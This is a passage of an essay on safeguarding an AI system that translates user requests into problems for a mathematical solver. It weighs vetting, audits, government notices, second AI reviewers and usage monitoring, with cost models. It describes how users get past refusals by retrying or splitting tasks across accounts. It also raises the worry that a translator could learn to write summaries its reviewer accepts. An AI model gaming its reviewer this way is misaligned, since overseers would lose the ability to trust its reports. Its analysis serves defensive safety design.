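| Whom it serves | The customer, and its own business | The research project and the university | The user, within the operator's rules |
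| What it knows best | The product and the buyer | The experiment | The conversation |
| Why it might approve too much | The sale | The grant | Training that rewards helpfulness |
| What discourages mistakes | Fines, prison, lost export privileges | Lost funding | Retraining by the operator |
| Who can overrule it | Licensing officers | The university and the funder | Nobody, unless the operator adds a reviewer |

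The translator has an advantage over the exporter and the scientist because it earns no commission and needs no grant. Its operator can also test it on thousands of invented cases and correct its mistakes, which nobody can do with an export manager. But the operator controls its training and earns money from answering requests. And because every copy of the translator is the same, a lie that works on one will probably work on all of them, whereas a buyer who has deceived one exporter still has to deceive the next.

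The argument supports a more modest conclusion, that the translator should ask what an answer will be used for, refuse obviously harmful requests, and refer doubtful ones to a reviewer that does not serve the user. American export officials expect companies to do something similar when they see a red flag.

### How solutions differ from shipments

A formal request produces a file, which its owner can easily copy. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000, after the knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software. The usual lesson is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy and share almost for free.

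Copying matters much more when a solution is general, such as a way to break into a popular browser. Encryption is useful to nearly everyone, but the best trajectory for one aircraft and one destination is of little use to anyone except the requester. A reviewer might reasonably spend more time on an answer that thousands of people could use than on one that fits a single drone.

A request to a solver also involves no shipment that customs could stop and no warehouse that officials could visit. The solver may finish within seconds, and a translator that took 30 minutes to check a request would lose many honest customers.

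A refused user can try again almost at once. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-0.9^n$, which reaches 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined user would learn from each refusal, which raises the chance of success further. The operator can count refusals and suspend the account, although the user may have others.

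The operator can keep a complete record of the conversation, the equations, the solution and the account. Export officials have nothing comparable for the many unlisted goods that leave without a license. If the operator learns in March that a customer was a front company, it can find everything the customer requested in January, along with similar requests from other accounts. It cannot take back the solutions, but it can work out what the customer now has and warn people who may be in danger.

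Automated review also takes so little labor that the operator can check every request, and can check each solution before releasing it. That would be impossible if each check required an official to travel. The difficulty begins when the software gives an unclear result and the case passes to a person.

### A million requests in a day

Suppose the trajectory service receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its automated check catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A human reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flagged request and works eight hours a day.

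The check flags 9 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Reviewing all 5,009 takes about 1,252 hours, or 157 people working a full day. In general, with $N$ requests, a harmful share $q$, a catch rate $s$, a false-alarm rate $f$, a review time $t$ and a working day $H$, the number of reviewers is

$$R=\frac{N\,[\,qs+(1-q)f\,]\,t}{H}$$

The 10 harmful requests and the 90% catch rate are illustrations. The false-alarm rate has a better basis, since Wybitul cites about 0.5% as the share of queries wrongly refused by Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters for language models. This rate is probably too low for a solver, because mathematics and engineering include far more dual-use problems than ordinary conversation does.

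| Change in assumptions | Flags a day | Harmful requests flagged | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,009 | 9 | 157 |
| False alarms fall to 0.05% | 509 | 9 | 16 |
| False alarms rise to 5% | 50,009 | 9 | 1,563 |
| The check catches 99% of harmful requests | 5,010 | 9.9 | 157 |
| 1,000 requests are harmful | 5,895 | 900 | 185 |
| Each review takes 2 minutes | 5,009 | 9 | 21 |

False alarms and review time determine nearly all of the cost. Catching more harmful requests adds almost nothing to the cost if false alarms stay the same, but false alarms tend to rise as well. An operator that wants to save money will be tempted to flag fewer requests overall, including harmful ones.

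In the original example, the service uses about 139 hours of human work for every harmful request it flags. That is a small amount of work if the request would have led to an attack on a barracks, but far too much if it would have led to a stolen homework answer. To have 157 people at work every day of the week, the service would have to employ about 220. With only 100 at work, the backlog would grow by about 1,800 requests a day.

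Human reviewers make mistakes too, and they are more likely to do so when harmful requests are rare. Only one flagged request in 557 is harmful. A reviewer who handles 32 a day would see a harmful one about every 17 working days, and might approve it without much thought after three weeks of harmless requests about blood deliveries and student projects.

These figures are a serious objection to sending every doubtful request to a person, but a weaker one to human review in general. Each day the service receives about 60 flags for every application the American licensing agency finishes, so it needs a way to settle most of them before a person looks. Export control and research review offer five measures that might help.

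### Vetted users

An operator can vet a customer once, then give that customer's requests less scrutiny. *Structured access* (2022) distinguishes controls built into an AI system from procedures that govern who may use it. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could turn away customers who want it for that, instead of removing medical text from the training data. Vetting customers suits a solver particularly well, because somebody else does the checking and the solver needs no knowledge of people.

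The basic identity check is inexpensive. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of existing identity services at under $2 per user. If all 5,009 flags came from different unverified users, checking their identities would cost at most about $10,000, while a single day of human review would cost about $63,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. An identity check does not show what someone plans to do, but it makes lying riskier and lets the operator link requests from the same person.

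If vetting removes 80% of the false alarms, the service needs 32 reviewers instead of 157. But if three of the ten harmful requests come from vetted accounts whose requests skip the check, the service will miss all three. Vetted accounts would also become more attractive to thieves.

It's harder to decide what to vet when requests are formal. A university can show that it has a biosafety committee, but there is no equivalent credential for solving differential equations. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general model. A similar rule for vehicles, materials and software might affect most requests to a solver. It would also exclude honest people in countries where the necessary documents are hard to get.

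Approval can also end suddenly when policy changes. The November 2026 US rule on remote computing abolished a scheme for vetted data centers, and Holland & Knight report that it also created an exception for certain preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates. A hospital that relied on a vetted account would want to know what happens to its deliveries if the operator changes the list of vetted accounts.

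### Signed statements and random audits

The operator could require a signed statement of use and audit some of the statements at random. The statement would take most users a minute, and the operator could close the account of anyone it catches lying. Losing an account would do little to deter someone who uses a false name and is in a country where the operator can't sue.

Random audits work badly when harmful requests are this rare. If auditors chose 1,000 of the million requests each day, they would pick a harmful one about once every 100 days on average. To match the 25% maximum in the American research policy, they would have to audit 250,000 requests a day. At 15 minutes per request, that would take more than 7,800 people.

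Random audits help measure how often the translator flags honest people, but they are nearly useless for measuring what it misses. In the example, an auditor who read 10,000 unflagged requests would have only about a 1% chance of finding the one harmful request that slipped through. The operator would learn more by having testers submit disguised requests and counting how many get through. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends such testing, and suggests giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in more effort.

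An outside auditor could also check whether the operator does what it claims. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes independent audits of chip exporters' customer checks. For a solver, the auditor would check whether the translator asks about use, whether anybody reads the answers, and whether the operator has told the translator to avoid awkward questions. This is probably the best form of audit to borrow, because it tests one company thoroughly instead of a million users superficially. But users who lie well can still deceive an operator that follows its procedures perfectly.

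### Notices from outside

A government agency may know something about a user that neither the translator nor its operator can discover. The agency could use an "is informed" notice to share its conclusion without revealing the evidence. Ordinary software between the translator and the solver could enforce the notice, so that the user would get no answer even after persuading the translator to approve a request.

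On June 12, 2026, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a notice, requiring a license before the company gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Reuters (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An American company had reportedly warned the government that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

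Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports the company's view that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. On June 26, a second letter allowed approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had first evaluated "diversion risks", a term for shipped goods, although the model stays on its owner's computers. The government then withdrew the controls entirely, and foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

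The episode shows that an outside notice can work within hours and that a broad one can do a lot of harm. Just Security points out that such letters usually name particular customers. A letter that named one suspicious organization would have spared everyone else, but Anthropic could have obeyed it only if it knew which accounts belonged to that organization. An operator that wants narrow notices therefore needs to verify its users' identities first.

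Notices also lack some of the protections of a license decision. The government does not publish them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials can move faster without a review, but nobody outside the department has to agree that the danger is real.

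It is unclear whether American export law covers a solver's answers. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued over the June letter, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a similar tension between the November rule and officials' earlier statements that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. An operator could still choose to obey notices, or a new law could require it to.

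Even with clear legal authority, notices might stop a known front company but would not stop ten harmful requests from people unknown to any agency.

### An independent second reviewer

The operator could add a second AI model that reads the conversation, the equations and the solution, but doesn't talk to the user and gains nothing from an approval. Its role would resemble that of the funder's staff in research review.

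The result depends on how the operator combines the two judgments. Suppose each model flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

- If a flag from either model sends the request to a person, the pair catches 99% of harmful requests, but the service needs 313 human reviewers.
- If both models must flag the request, the pair catches 81%, raises about 25 false alarms a day, and needs only two human reviewers.

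Needing two human reviewers instead of 157 would be a large saving in staff for one extra missed request a day, but it depends on the two models making independent mistakes. If the second model comes from the same developer and was trained on similar examples, both will probably misjudge the same requests, including unusual but honest ones and well-disguised ones. In the extreme case, the two models make exactly the same mistakes and the second adds nothing.

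The second reviewer should read the user's original words and the final equations, because a translator that learns which summaries its reviewer accepts may start to write that kind of summary, even if nobody intended it. *Thoughts on Human Models* raises the same worry about transit designs. The reviewer could also simulate the solution and see, for example, that the aircraft reaches the clinic at 60 meters per second without dropping anything.

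*A list of core AI safety problems* recommends something similar for a different danger, a superintelligent system that deceives its supervisors. People would audit formal specifications and use simulated consequences only to look for safety requirements they had forgotten. That would catch the missing rule about houses, but it would not reveal what the aircraft is carrying if the conversation contains a consistent lie.

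A program that checks proofs cannot take the second reviewer's place. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers accepting only machine-checkable proofs from an AI system that might be malicious, but doubts that this would work, partly because people know how to verify very few of the outputs they want. A proof checker also cannot judge a request's purpose, because it tests only whether the answer is correct. It can confirm that a trajectory is the fastest possible, but that result could also help an attacker.

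Testing the translator and the solver separately would not be enough either. Franco and Gershenson argue that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. A translator that refuses to discuss weapons and a solver that has no information about them might each pass every test, then together produce an attack route from a request about parcels. The second reviewer therefore has to judge their combined output.

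### Checks on later use

Export officials can inspect a motor after delivery. The American rule on remote computing goes further by making suppliers prepare for changes of use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require permission. The supplier must also keep records of how the data center checks its own customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies already providing this access above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

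A solver's operator could make customers promise to report a change of use, but their later requests are better evidence of one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests checking whether a user's queries over time match the stated intention. Suppose a hospital logistics company first asks for single flights to clinics. In its third month, it removes the condition that the aircraft must land, then asks how 40 aircraft can arrive at one place in the same second. Each request has innocent explanations, and a reviewer who saw only one might accept it, but the sequence warrants a call to the company.

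Users may try to avoid review by dividing their work between days or accounts. Bank customers did this when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and the government eventually made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. A solver's operator could similarly ban splitting a task to avoid review. To enforce the ban, the operator would need to show that two accounts belong to the same person and that the user had no ordinary reason to split the task, since engineers routinely divide large problems into smaller ones.

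The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a record detailed enough to reveal a change of purpose also reveals a company's designs and a scientist's unpublished ideas. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and suggests logging systems that protect privacy. The comparison would not cover customers whose requests the operator doesn't keep.

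*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) points out that measures taken after misuse can discourage further attempts. An operator can close the account, warn other services and give investigators the record of requests. But a user who needs only one answer can leave before any pattern appears. Later checks are therefore most useful against projects that need many solutions, such as designing a new aircraft. They are nearly useless against someone who already has an aircraft and wants a single route for it.
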